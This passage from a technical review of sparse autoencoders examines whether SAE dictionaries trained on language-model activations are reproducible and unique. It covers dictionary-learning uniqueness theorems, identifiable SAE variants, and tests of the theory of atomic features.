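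Unstable latents typically respond to letter strings, and for these it is especially hard to tell whether a latent is unstable because its feature is rare or because the grouping is arbitrary. English has thousands of word beginnings, and a dictionary may have room for only some of them. But runs can also group them differently, and one unstable latent responded to words starting with "wa", "por", "po" or similar letters. SAE stitching, which Leask and colleagues used on dictionaries of different sizes, could help separate these explanations. Adding an unmatched latent to the other run's dictionary should lower the reconstruction error only if that dictionary was missing something.

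### Does the pooled list level off?

If each run finds a different part of one large set of features, combining enough runs should eventually reveal the whole set. The number of distinct latents would then stop growing.

The pool of distinct latents was still growing after nine runs on Pythia-160M. The second run adds about 19,000 latents that have no counterpart among the 32,768 in the first, and the ninth still adds about 11,500 that have no counterpart in any earlier run. Each run in between must add a number between those two, so the total after nine runs is between 132,000 and 177,000, or four to five times the size of one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one run and got a much better fit when they let the curve settle above zero. If that fit holds for further runs, the pool will keep growing by a roughly constant amount with each run.

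The 96 runs on GPT-2 allow a rougher estimate of how many new latents a run adds after many more runs. At most about 10% of a run's latents, or about 1,600, can be new at that point, because any latent without a match in the other 95 runs belongs to the unstable group. The latents that never recurred had an effective rank of about 450. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of directions, so a typical run contains at least about 450 latents that none of the other 95 runs found. The pool is still growing, but far more slowly than it did for Pythia, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions.

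This growth is poor evidence that the network has an unlimited number of features. A latent that fits noise would count as new in every run, and a 768-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of directions with pairwise cosines below 0.7. The total may therefore never level off, even if the network has a small, fixed set of features.

A more useful number might be how many features appear in at least half of all runs. Each of these has a 97% chance of appearing in the first five runs, so the count should level off quickly. But which latents recur also depends on the dictionary size the analyst chose, the SAE type and the cut-off. The count is well defined for a given training procedure but would probably change with another.

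### Agreement by selection and by constraint

Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often in their pool, which had no near-duplicates, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had slightly better automatic descriptions, but was somewhat worse at removing one concept without disturbing others. During the brief training, some of the chosen latents moved towards less reproducible directions. Those directions evidently help with reconstruction, so unstable latents should not all be dismissed as noise.

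Other methods restrict what a single run can learn. Archetypal SAEs keep every decoder direction within the convex hull of the activations, so each direction is a weighted average of real data. This improved agreement between runs on vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text.

Ordered SAEs extend the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs by giving each latent its own place in a sequence. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tested them on synthetic data with 100 features. Average cosine similarity to the true features rose from 0.48 for an ordinary SAE to 0.81, and average similarity between runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, the first thousand or so latents agreed better across runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but later latents agreed less well, and the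 average over all 4,096 was lower.

Agreement that comes from a constraint is weak evidence that the shared features are real. In the extreme case, runs with the same seed and data agree perfectly, whatever features they find. Principal component analysis also always returns the same directions, up to sign, whether or not they match any features. A constraint can also raise agreement while making the dictionary worse. When *Beyond SAEs* left out ConSDL's penalty on similar latents, agreement on the image model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates.

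The evidence is stronger when the constraint also brings latents closer to known features, as ordering did on synthetic data. For real networks, researchers could train the constrained SAE on a network with random weights as a check, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with TopK. If the runs agreed just as well there, the constraint would be producing the agreement.

Pooling avoids part of this problem because it selects latents that separate runs had already found. But those runs share a loss function, which can lead them all to the same mistake. The L1 penalty favours a latent for "starts with L but isn't lion" whatever the seed, so such a latent could recur in every run. Runs may also agree best at a sparsity setting that mixes features together. For TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues tested settings from 20 to 640 active latents and found the highest agreement at 80, whereas Chanin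 and Garriga-Alonso tentatively put the right number for the same model at about 200.

Disagreement between runs can be just as misleading, because runs can disagree even when the data has a correct list of features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data that had only 80 features. The best latents in each run matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77, because the spare latents differed from run to run.

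Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a universal list of features. Song and colleagues still object, arguing that high agreement across seeds is achievable and that even a merely useful division is more valuable when others can reproduce it. That is a good reason to report agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity, but it does not settle whether the features are the network's own. Song and colleagues accept that a highly consistent dictionary can still give unfaithful explanations.

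## Conditions under which a sparse decomposition is unique

When two training runs produce different dictionaries, there are two possible reasons. The activations may allow several equally good decompositions, or they may allow only one, which at least one of the runs missed. Mathematicians studied this problem long before SAEs became popular, in work on dictionary learning, which means writing data as sums of a few directions from an unknown list. It helps to separate four questions:

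- Given the dictionary, does each activation have only one sparse code, meaning one set of latent strengths that reconstructs it?
- Given the activations, the dictionary size m and the sparsity k, is only one dictionary possible?
- Is it still the only one if m and k may vary?
- Does training find it?

The older theorems fix m and k, and Peng and colleagues developed their theory of atomic features partly to answer the third question.

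### One code for each activation

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, so that a code f reconstructs the activation Df (leaving out the SAE's constant vector). A group of columns is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero although the weights are not all zero. The spark of D is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a short proof that codes with at most k active latents are unique if the spark is above 2k:

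1. If Df = Df′, then D(f − f′) = 0, and f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries.
2. If f and f′ differed, 2k or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark. So f = f′.

The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes fails this test at k = 2, because

blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square

These four directions are linearly dependent and no three are, so the spark is 4, and codes are unique with one active latent but not with two. The six directions for single colours and shapes are perpendicular, so their codes are unique at every k, but a unique code can still omit information. If both objects appeared in one scene, the six-latent code would list blue, red, square and circle without showing which colour belongs to which shape.

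In n dimensions, the spark is at most n + 1, and a matrix of random Gaussian numbers reaches that maximum with probability 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a code in such a dictionary is unique if it has at most 2,048 active latents. Computing the spark of a learned dictionary, however, means searching through an enormous number of groups of columns.

Coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns, written μ. Suppose a weighted sum of p columns of length 1 is zero, and look at the column with the largest weight. The other p − 1 columns have to cancel it, and each contributes at most μ times that weight along its direction. So (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, which means that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Codes with k active latents are therefore unique if

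μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Bruckstein and colleagues also show that, under this condition, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the code by choosing one direction at a time and refitting the strengths.

For a dictionary with 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions and k = 64, coherence would have to be below 0.0079. No such dictionary exists, because the Welch bound puts a floor under the coherence of any m directions in n dimensions:

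μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

Here the coherence floor is 0.0154, and even a dictionary that reached it would have guaranteed uniqueness only up to k = 33. Learned dictionaries have much weaker guarantees, since a single pair of latents with a cosine above 1/3 breaks the guarantee at k = 2. But coherence depends only on the most similar pair, so codes can still be unique when the guarantee fails.

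The restricted isometry property is a weaker requirement. It holds if there is a δ below 1 such that every z with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Uniqueness needs only the left inequality, which Peng and colleagues assume. Setting z = f − f′ shows that two codes with the same reconstruction must be equal. Unlike the spark, the property also covers imperfect reconstruction. If two codes each reconstruct an activation with an error of length at most ε, the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

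Random dictionaries have this property with high probability if n ≥ C·k·log(m/k) for some constant C. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) builds on this standard result. For the sizes above, k·log(m/k) is about 490, and n = 4,096 is more than eight times that, so the property is at least plausible. But training does not produce random directions. Two latents with a cosine of 0.99 are enough to reduce √(1 − δ) to 0.1, and the codes could then differ by 20ε.

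### One dictionary for the data

Several dictionaries can fit the same activations even when each input has a unique code in a given dictionary. The six-latent dictionary, with every colour and shape at strength 1, is an example. Any vector v can be added to its three colour directions and subtracted from its three shape directions. Each input activates one colour and one shape, so v cancels and the reconstruction stays perfect. Infinitely many six-latent dictionaries with k = 2 therefore reconstruct these nine activations perfectly.

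If colour and shape vary in strength independently, an input can have blue at strength 2 and square at strength 1, and the vector v no longer cancels. The nine-latent dictionary also fails to reconstruct such an input, however many latents are active, because every weighted sum of its directions contains as much colour as shape.

With these richer data, the six original directions are the only six that work at k = 2. All mixtures of one colour and one shape lie in a plane, which gives nine planes. Six latents form 15 pairs, so among 16 mixtures of blue and square in different proportions, at least two must use the same pair. That pair then spans the blue-square plane. The same holds for the other planes, so the nine planes need nine different pairs, and each latent lies in three planes on average. But only the original colour and shape directions lie in more than one plane, and each lies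 in exactly three. Every latent must therefore be one of the originals, apart from scaling.

General theorems use similar reasoning. In *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved uniqueness for data with at least k + 1 examples of every combination of k latents. Examples of the same combination must span k dimensions, and any k + 1 examples that do not all share a combination must span k + 1. The theorem also requires the competing codes to meet these conditions and the competing dictionary to pass the spark test.

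Hillar and Sommer removed the assumptions about competitors. If the original dictionary has a spark above 2k and the data contain k + 1 randomly drawn examples of each combination, then with probability 1 any other dictionary of size m that reconstructs the data with k active latents is the same up to order and scaling. The number of examples is

(k + 1) · m! / (k!(m − k)!)

For 131,072 latents and k = 64, this condition requires about 10²⁴⁰ activations, while SAEs train on billions. More text would not help much, since most combinations of 64 concepts never occur in any text.

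These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. In the colour example, the dictionary is unique even though only nine of the 15 pairs occur. Hillar and Sommer also note that computer experiments with moderately compressed data suggest that less data is needed than their bounds require. Reconstruction does not have to be exact either. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries* (2016) proves a version for noisy data, in which the error in the recovered dictionary grows at most in proportion to the noise. That version still needs more than one example per combination, so it is equally impractical at SAE sizes.

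### Do trained SAEs meet the conditions?

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes SAEs towards these conditions. Their argument uses the "round-trip property", which holds if decoding any code f with k active latents and encoding the result gives back f. The property implies the spark condition, because encoding a reconstruction gives back only one code, so two different codes with k active latents can't have the same reconstruction. They conclude that TopK SAEs with perfect reconstruction must agree if the data are rich enough.

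Perfect reconstruction implies the round trip only for codes that the encoder actually produces, since decoding such a code returns the original activation, which the encoder maps back to the same code. It implies nothing about combinations that never occur, so it does not justify the word "any". A dictionary could even contain two identical latents, which would make its spark 2, and still reconstruct everything perfectly. The training loss does not directly penalize this.

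The conditions can hold in small experiments. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations in 8 dimensions from 16 features, with three present at a time. Hillar and Sommer's formula requires 2,240 examples for this setup. TopK SAEs with the correct size and k matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that the true dictionary becomes the only optimum of the SAE loss as features become extremely rare. They assume that the features are independent, that no two feature directions have a positive cosine, and that the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. In the limit, almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. This is a much easier problem than decomposing language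 model activations, for which SAEs typically use dozens of active latents.

### When the loss prefers another dictionary

Uniqueness theorems about exact reconstruction do not rank dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly, but an L1 penalty does. Assuming an ideal encoder, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives a condition that every local minimum of the L1 loss must meet.

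For two latents i and j that are each sometimes silent, let θ be the angle between their decoder directions and aᵢ the average strength of latent i. Collect the values of

(fᵢ − aᵢ)/aᵢ

over all inputs on which latent j is silent. The number −cos θ has to lie between the smallest and largest of these values. As noted earlier, sparse features that occur independently meet this condition.

A parent and child cannot meet this condition. Whenever "starts with L" is inactive, "lion" is inactive too, so the expression always equals −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. A dictionary with separate latents for a parent and its child is therefore never a local minimum, whatever the angle between them. This generalises the earlier calculation in which absorption steadily lowered the loss for perpendicular features. Absorption and complete splitting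 both avoid this problem because their latents never fire together. So the L1 loss could have a single optimum that every run finds but that isn't the faithful dictionary.

Trained SAEs behave as the condition predicts. Among 3,700 frequently active latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on OpenWebText, the text used for training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was, which made the two a parent and child. The result on the training text is good evidence that the objective shapes which latents can coexist. It is little evidence about whether GPT-2 itself has parent and child features, because the SAE would not show them even if they existed. An SAE can also satisfy the condition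 without having reached an optimum, since the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

### What a one-step encoder cannot compute

Even the right dictionary can give wrong codes. In an example from Cui and colleagues, three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE with exactly these directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

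Two separate failures contribute to this. First, the three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and no method could distinguish (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) from (0.4, 0.2, 0) using the activation alone. Second, the encoder also fails to find (0.4, 0.2, 0), even though it is the only code for this activation with at most two active latents and no negative strengths. Each direction has a cosine of −1/2 with the other, so the encoder computes 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the first latent and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for the second.

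Changing the encoder weights would not solve the problem for all inputs. A one-step encoder computes only one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates for each latent, but the correct strength of the first latent is a different weighted sum depending on whether the second or third latent is active.

An encoder that takes several steps can correct its first estimate, (0.3, 0, 0). It subtracts the reconstruction from the activation and uses the remainder to update the estimate to (0.3, 0.15, 0). The next step gives (0.375, 0.15, 0), and further steps approach (0.4, 0.2, 0).

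A weak encoder can also distort the dictionary, since training can lower the error by tilting decoder directions to compensate for the wrong strengths the encoder assigns. Two runs may therefore learn differently distorted dictionaries even if the data allow only one exact dictionary. In the ConSDL experiments on synthetic data, a better solver improved the dictionary as well as the codes, which fits this explanation.

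### Local optima

Training can also stop at a suboptimal dictionary. Suppose two latents have both learned feature A while a third covers a mixture of B and C. The best change would be to move one duplicate to B. But in a ReLU or TopK SAE, the reconstruction error adjusts a latent only on inputs where it fires, so if the duplicates fire only on A, they get no signal from B or C. Training from another seed might get stuck on a different mixture.

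Hillar and Sommer's theorems do not address convergence, which they list as an open problem. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) studies when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the objective used by K-SVD, a classical learning algorithm. This guarantees at most that training can stay at the true dictionary if it starts close enough. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) goes further and proves that a modified SAE training algorithm, called Bias Adaptation, recovers all the features if the data follow a particular statistical model.

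In the synthetic experiment by Wang and colleagues, training of plain SAEs clearly failed. The data had 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five present at a time and random Gaussian directions, so the spark is 81 with probability 1, and uniqueness requires only 11. Plain SAEs nevertheless recovered the features poorly, with an average reconstruction error of 0.026, compared with 0.007 for ordered SAEs. Ordering only restricts the solutions available to an SAE, so the plain SAEs could have reached the lower error too. Their disagreement across seeds therefore does not show that the data allowed several equally good decompositions.

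*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that, for N activations and an ideal encoder, every local minimum of the L1 loss is a global one if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents, which is 500,500 for a thousand activations. At that size, however, one optimal solution gives every activation its own latent. Activations on the same ray from the constant vector can share a latent, so the number of latents needed depends on the number of rays in the data. In the colour example with independent strengths, every new proportion of blue to square would add a ray.

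### SAEs designed to be identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. They require both because a stable dictionary can still have ambiguous codes, as the nine-latent dictionary does at k = 2.

Their theorem requires the restricted isometry property only for sets of latents that two actual inputs activate between them. It also requires small reconstruction error, enough variety in which latents fire together, and enough variety in their strengths. The six-latent dictionary with independent strengths satisfies these requirements. With fixed strengths it fails the last one, and its decomposition is indeed not unique, because v can then shift the directions freely. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language,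 Nelson and colleagues found that their original requirement on strengths was too weak and corrected it.

The requirement on combinations means that for any two latents, there must be two inputs, one activating each, that have no active latents in common. A faithful dictionary with "lion" and "starts with L" can't satisfy this, since every input that activates "lion" also activates "starts with L". The absorbing dictionary can satisfy it because its two latents never fire together. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a faithful hierarchy is unique, and it could apply to two SAEs that share the same absorption.

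Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and allows negative strengths, so one latent can replace two that point in opposite directions. The iSAE adds a penalty that encourages restricted isometry, and the iSAE-ME also has a five-step encoder. They tested each version on synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and on activations from Pythia-160M and DINOv2. In each cell below, the first number is the average absolute cosine between matched latents from two runs. The second is the overlap between the two runs' codes, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

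| | Synthetic | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

On synthetic data, the full method makes the runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia, plain AbsTopK is the most stable version and the full method is the least stable. With 40 active latents per input, an overlap of 0.63 means about 31 are the same in both runs, compared with about 23 for TopK.

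Replacing AbsTopK's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit raised the code overlap from 0.49 to 0.91 on synthetic data but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.40 on Pythia. The one-step encoder was therefore the main obstacle on synthetic data, but it is probably not the main cause of disagreement on real activations.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the problem instead, because the iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia but agreed least across runs. They add that their dictionaries may be too small. The same result could arise if the activations allow many decompositions of similar quality, because a more flexible encoder could then reach more of them. Wang and colleagues could identify failed training because they knew a better solution existed, but nobody knows the lowest achievable error for Pythia.

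The current level of error is too high for the theorem to distinguish between these explanations. The iSAE-ME's squared error on Pythia was 0.148 for activations scaled to length 1, which corresponds to an error of length ε = 0.38. Even with perfect restricted isometry (δ = 0) and identical dictionaries, the bound of 2ε allows two codes to differ by 0.77, more than three quarters of the activation's length.

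## The theory of atomic features and its tests

Peng and colleagues assume that an exact list of features exists, work out what properties undersized and imperfectly trained dictionaries should then have in common, and test whether real dictionaries share these properties. They do not check whether trained SAEs meet the conditions for uniqueness. Their work provides the strongest current case that a network has a definite list of features.

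### One economical dictionary

The theory's postulate is that there are M directions, called atoms, and that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of them with positive strengths. The matrix A of atoms must also satisfy the lower bound from restricted isometry, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, which keeps any 2K atoms well separated. With γ = 0.5, for example, no two atoms can have a cosine above 0.75.

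Unlike the classical uniqueness theorems, the first theorem of Peng and colleagues lets both the dictionary size m and the sparsity k vary. It requires rich inputs, meaning that every set of K atoms occurs together, in such varied strengths that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the results. Suppose another well-separated dictionary also reconstructs every activation exactly. Then:

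- its k is at least K;
- if it has exactly M latents and k = K, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order;
- if it has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K of them on some input.

The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any K atoms. Each activation built from them lies in the span of some k rival directions. There are finitely many such groups, and finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover rich inputs, so one group must span everything the K atoms span. Hence k ≥ K.
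2. If k = K, the two spans are equal. Two sets of atoms that share a single atom have spans that meet in that atom's line. The corresponding rival groups must meet in the same line, so the atom is in the rival dictionary.
3. Now suppose k is below 2K, and link each atom to the rival directions that reconstruct it. By step 1, any K atoms link to at most 2K − 1 rival directions in total. Any 2K or fewer atoms are linearly independent, so they link to at least as many directions as there are atoms.
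4. A new lemma, which builds on Hall's marriage theorem, shows that these two facts let us pair every atom with a different rival direction. The rival dictionary therefore has at least M latents.

Step 2 also works for dictionaries with more than M latents. At k = K, such a dictionary contains every atom, and its remaining latents are never active. So if the postulate is true and the inputs are rich, the number of features is definite.

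Shortening the list can much more than double the number of active latents needed. For almost every choice of M atomic directions in d dimensions, a dictionary with m latents must use at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M of its latents on some input. In 4,096 dimensions, shortening the list by a tenth would require at least 411 active latents on some input. This result covers typical directions, but the directions of related concepts may not be typical.

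In the coloured-shapes example, when every strength is fixed at 1, the nine combination directions meet the postulate with M = 9 and K = 1, so they are the atoms. The six-latent dictionary is smaller but uses twice as many latents per input, the minimum that the theorem allows. When colour and shape vary in strength independently, the nine combinations no longer meet the postulate. Atoms are therefore the directions that describe each input with the fewest parts, given how the inputs vary. They don't have to be the simplest concepts or the states that later layers respond to.

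In the extreme case, where all the activations in a collection point in clearly different directions, there is one atom per activation. This probably doesn't happen with real text, because paraphrases have nearly the same activation and so violate the separation requirement.

Richness is a demanding condition. A shape is never both red and blue, and "lion" never occurs without "starts with L", so neither example meets the condition and the theorem doesn't apply directly to them. Peng and colleagues treat parent and child features separately.

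### What a small dictionary recovers

Nobody knows M, and any dictionary we train may be too small. The second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries of this kind. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A well-trained dictionary with m latents and k = K contains a close match for every atom with

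pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. "Well-trained" means that the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The inputs must also separate the atoms, so that whenever one atom is active, any other has at least some fixed chance of being absent.

A dictionary that keeps only the m most common atoms has an error of at most K·T(m), so a well-trained dictionary also has a small error. It must therefore reconstruct most combinations of common atoms accurately, which means that groups of its latents must span nearly the same spaces as those combinations. These spaces intersect at the individual atoms, as in step 2 above.

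The guarantee is weak. If prevalence follows a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−α) and α above 1, it covers about m^(1 − 1/α) atoms, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, 131,072 latents would cover about 7 atoms if α is 1.2, 360 if α is 2 and 2,600 if α is 3. The constant weakens the guarantee much further. For K = 8 and γ = 0.5, the proof gives a value of C above 10²⁰⁰, so in practice it guarantees nothing for an undersized dictionary.

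In simulations, SAEs do far better than the bound guarantees. Peng and colleagues generated activations in 512 dimensions from 4,096 atoms, with eight active at a time and α = 1.6. In each of the smaller dictionaries, an average of 94% to 96% of latents had a match by firing pattern in every larger one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose because it has to hold for any dictionary with a low enough error, including ones that training would never produce.

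### Parents and children

A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which the parent is always active together with exactly one child. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has a latent for the parent and one for each child, but it identifies them only by when they fire. If p and c are the directions of a parent and child, with strengths a and b, then for any λ ≥ 0

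a·p + b·c = (a + λb)·p + b·(c − λp)

Both sides have the same number of atoms and describe the same activation with two latents that fire on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs. If p and c are perpendicular, the new child direction has a cosine of 1/√(1 + λ²) with the old one, which is below 0.7 once λ exceeds about 1.02. An analyst who matched latents by direction would then count two children, while one who matched them by when they fire would count one.

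A negative λ gives feature absorption because it reduces the parent's strength whenever the child is active. Chanin and colleagues assume that parent and child are equally strong, so the parent's latent can fall to exactly zero. The recovery theorem assumes that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. Absorbing the parent completely would then require negative strengths, which a standard SAE can't produce. So the theorem rules out absorption only for networks in which the child is sometimes stronger.

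The recovery theorem and the result from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that a parent and its child never coexist at an optimum of the L1 loss can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because they concern different objectives. An L1 penalty increases with all latent activity, so merging the parent into the child always reduces it. The recovery theorem sets a fixed limit of K active latents, and its objective does not favor using fewer.

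The difference matters for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which were trained with an L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too high. But the condition in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so lowering it might not restore the parent features.

### Do latents persist in larger dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, raising k from 32 to 128 as the number of latents grew.

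If small dictionaries contain the most common atoms, their latents should reappear in all larger ones. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. Matching by firing pattern instead gave 60% and 66%.

Three of the Gemini dictionaries also had a second run with another seed, which gives something to compare persistence with:

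| Latents in the dictionary | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

Persistence across dictionary sizes is a stricter test than agreement between seeds. In a dictionary of 512 latents, almost every latent recurs in a second run with a different seed, but four in ten don't persist in larger dictionaries. According to the theory, those latents are mixtures of atoms that training finds each time. At 32,768 latents, changing the size loses only slightly more latents than changing the seed, although there are only two larger dictionaries to compare with.

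More common latents were more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, when one latent in a pair persisted and the other did not, the more common one was the persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller dictionaries, but more narrow ones. When the researchers instead sorted the same embeddings into clusters, the clusters shrank as their number grew. Part of this difference comes from the methods themselves, because each text belongs to only one cluster but can activate up to k latents.

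These results make a common core of features much more plausible. They do less to test the theorem, because its guarantee is so weak that a persistence rate of 5% would not have contradicted it.

### Do they recur in other data?

If features are atomic, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one of Wikipedia-based datasets and one of datasets not based on Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match in another dictionary. For principal components, the match rate was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

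The highest figures may partly reflect shared data, because one collection contained all the others. The comparison with principal components is also a weak test, since these must be perpendicular and can rotate when the data change slightly. Still, the overlap would be hard to explain if an SAE's latents were arbitrary.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the paper, also predicts that different models share features. At 131,072 latents, about 11,000 Gemini latents (8%) had a Nemotron counterpart whose firing correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000. The matches include latents for trade tariffs and for half-angle identities in trigonometry. The low share doesn't count against the uniqueness theorem, which doesn't require any overlap between models.

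### Parents that disappear and return

The hierarchy test used categories from three known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the taxonomy of species. For each category, the researchers chose the latent that best identified it on half of the examples and scored that latent on the other half. The average score at every level of the three hierarchies was highest in autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

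For some categories, recovery of the parent first fell and then rose as the dictionary grew. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting. The table shows how often the Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on four groups of those words.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
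| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those words in place of the general latent. Each of their directions was a mixture of the parent and a child. At 131,072 latents, the general latent reappeared and the children had their own latents.

The researchers call such mixtures molecules and illustrate them with a parent feature, "pet", and its two children, "cat" and "dog". With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal. With two, the best pair is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on all pets. Three latents can represent the parent and both children separately, but if "pet" and "cat" always have the same strength, two latents already reconstruct everything. The parent gets its own latent only if the strengths vary separately and k is large enough for parent and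 child to fire together.

Matching by direction can miss this kind of splitting. The "a" latent at 2,048 still pointed in almost the same direction as the later "a" latent, although it had stopped firing on most "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Such cases may partly explain why persistence rates are lower when latents are matched by firing pattern.

The largest Gemini dictionary also had nearly 115,000 pairs of latents that looked like parents and children, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns". A pair qualifies if the parent fires on at least about 70% of the child's inputs, so a parent with many absorbed cases could still be included.

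### Is splitting just a wrong value of k?

The smaller dictionaries in the table had k = 32 and the largest had k = 128. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 throughout, the loss of parents disappeared. They trained a 4,096-latent dictionary at that setting, but not a 2,048-latent one. Too low a k therefore seems to cause most of the splitting in these hierarchies, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too few active latents force features to mix.

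This helps the theory because it attributes splitting to the analyst's settings. It also removes some of the evidence for the theory. The theory's most surprising prediction was that lost parents would return, but no parents were lost when k was fixed.

Related features should stop sharing a direction once molecules break up into atoms. The median cosine between latents for "a" prefixes did fall, from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072. But the same change of k affects this comparison, since k doubled between the two dictionaries, so the fall may not be due to dictionary size alone.

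Raising k does not always improve stability either. At k = 128, the share of 4,096-latent Gemini directions that persisted fell from 73% to 59%. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70M, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256. Pythia-70M represents each token with only 512 numbers. At k = 256, the postulate would require every group of 512 latents to be well separated in those 512 dimensions, which is hardly possible for a large dictionary.

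Setting k too high can even cause splitting. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) used synthetic data with four features present at a time to test dictionaries whose units are small groups of directions. When the dictionary could use eight units per input, every feature was split across several of them. The theory therefore requires k to be close to K, and nobody knows K for a real network.

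### Which earlier results does the theory explain?

The theory explains the novel latents that Leask and colleagues found in larger dictionaries well, since dictionaries should recover atoms in order of prevalence. Peng and colleagues would call the decomposable latents in those dictionaries molecules, which form when k is too low or the sparsity penalty is too strong.

They also decompose a small dictionary's latents into those of a larger one. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fires on the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. Using the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms, they rebuilt this latent's direction from 17 of them, including one for each of those meanings. Meta-latents resemble a small dictionary's latents and can express a large dictionary's directions, so decomposition works both ways and does not show which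 set is more basic. A better test would be to train a meta-SAE with an adequate k on a large dictionary. If the dictionary's latents were atoms, the meta-SAE should find little shared structure among them.

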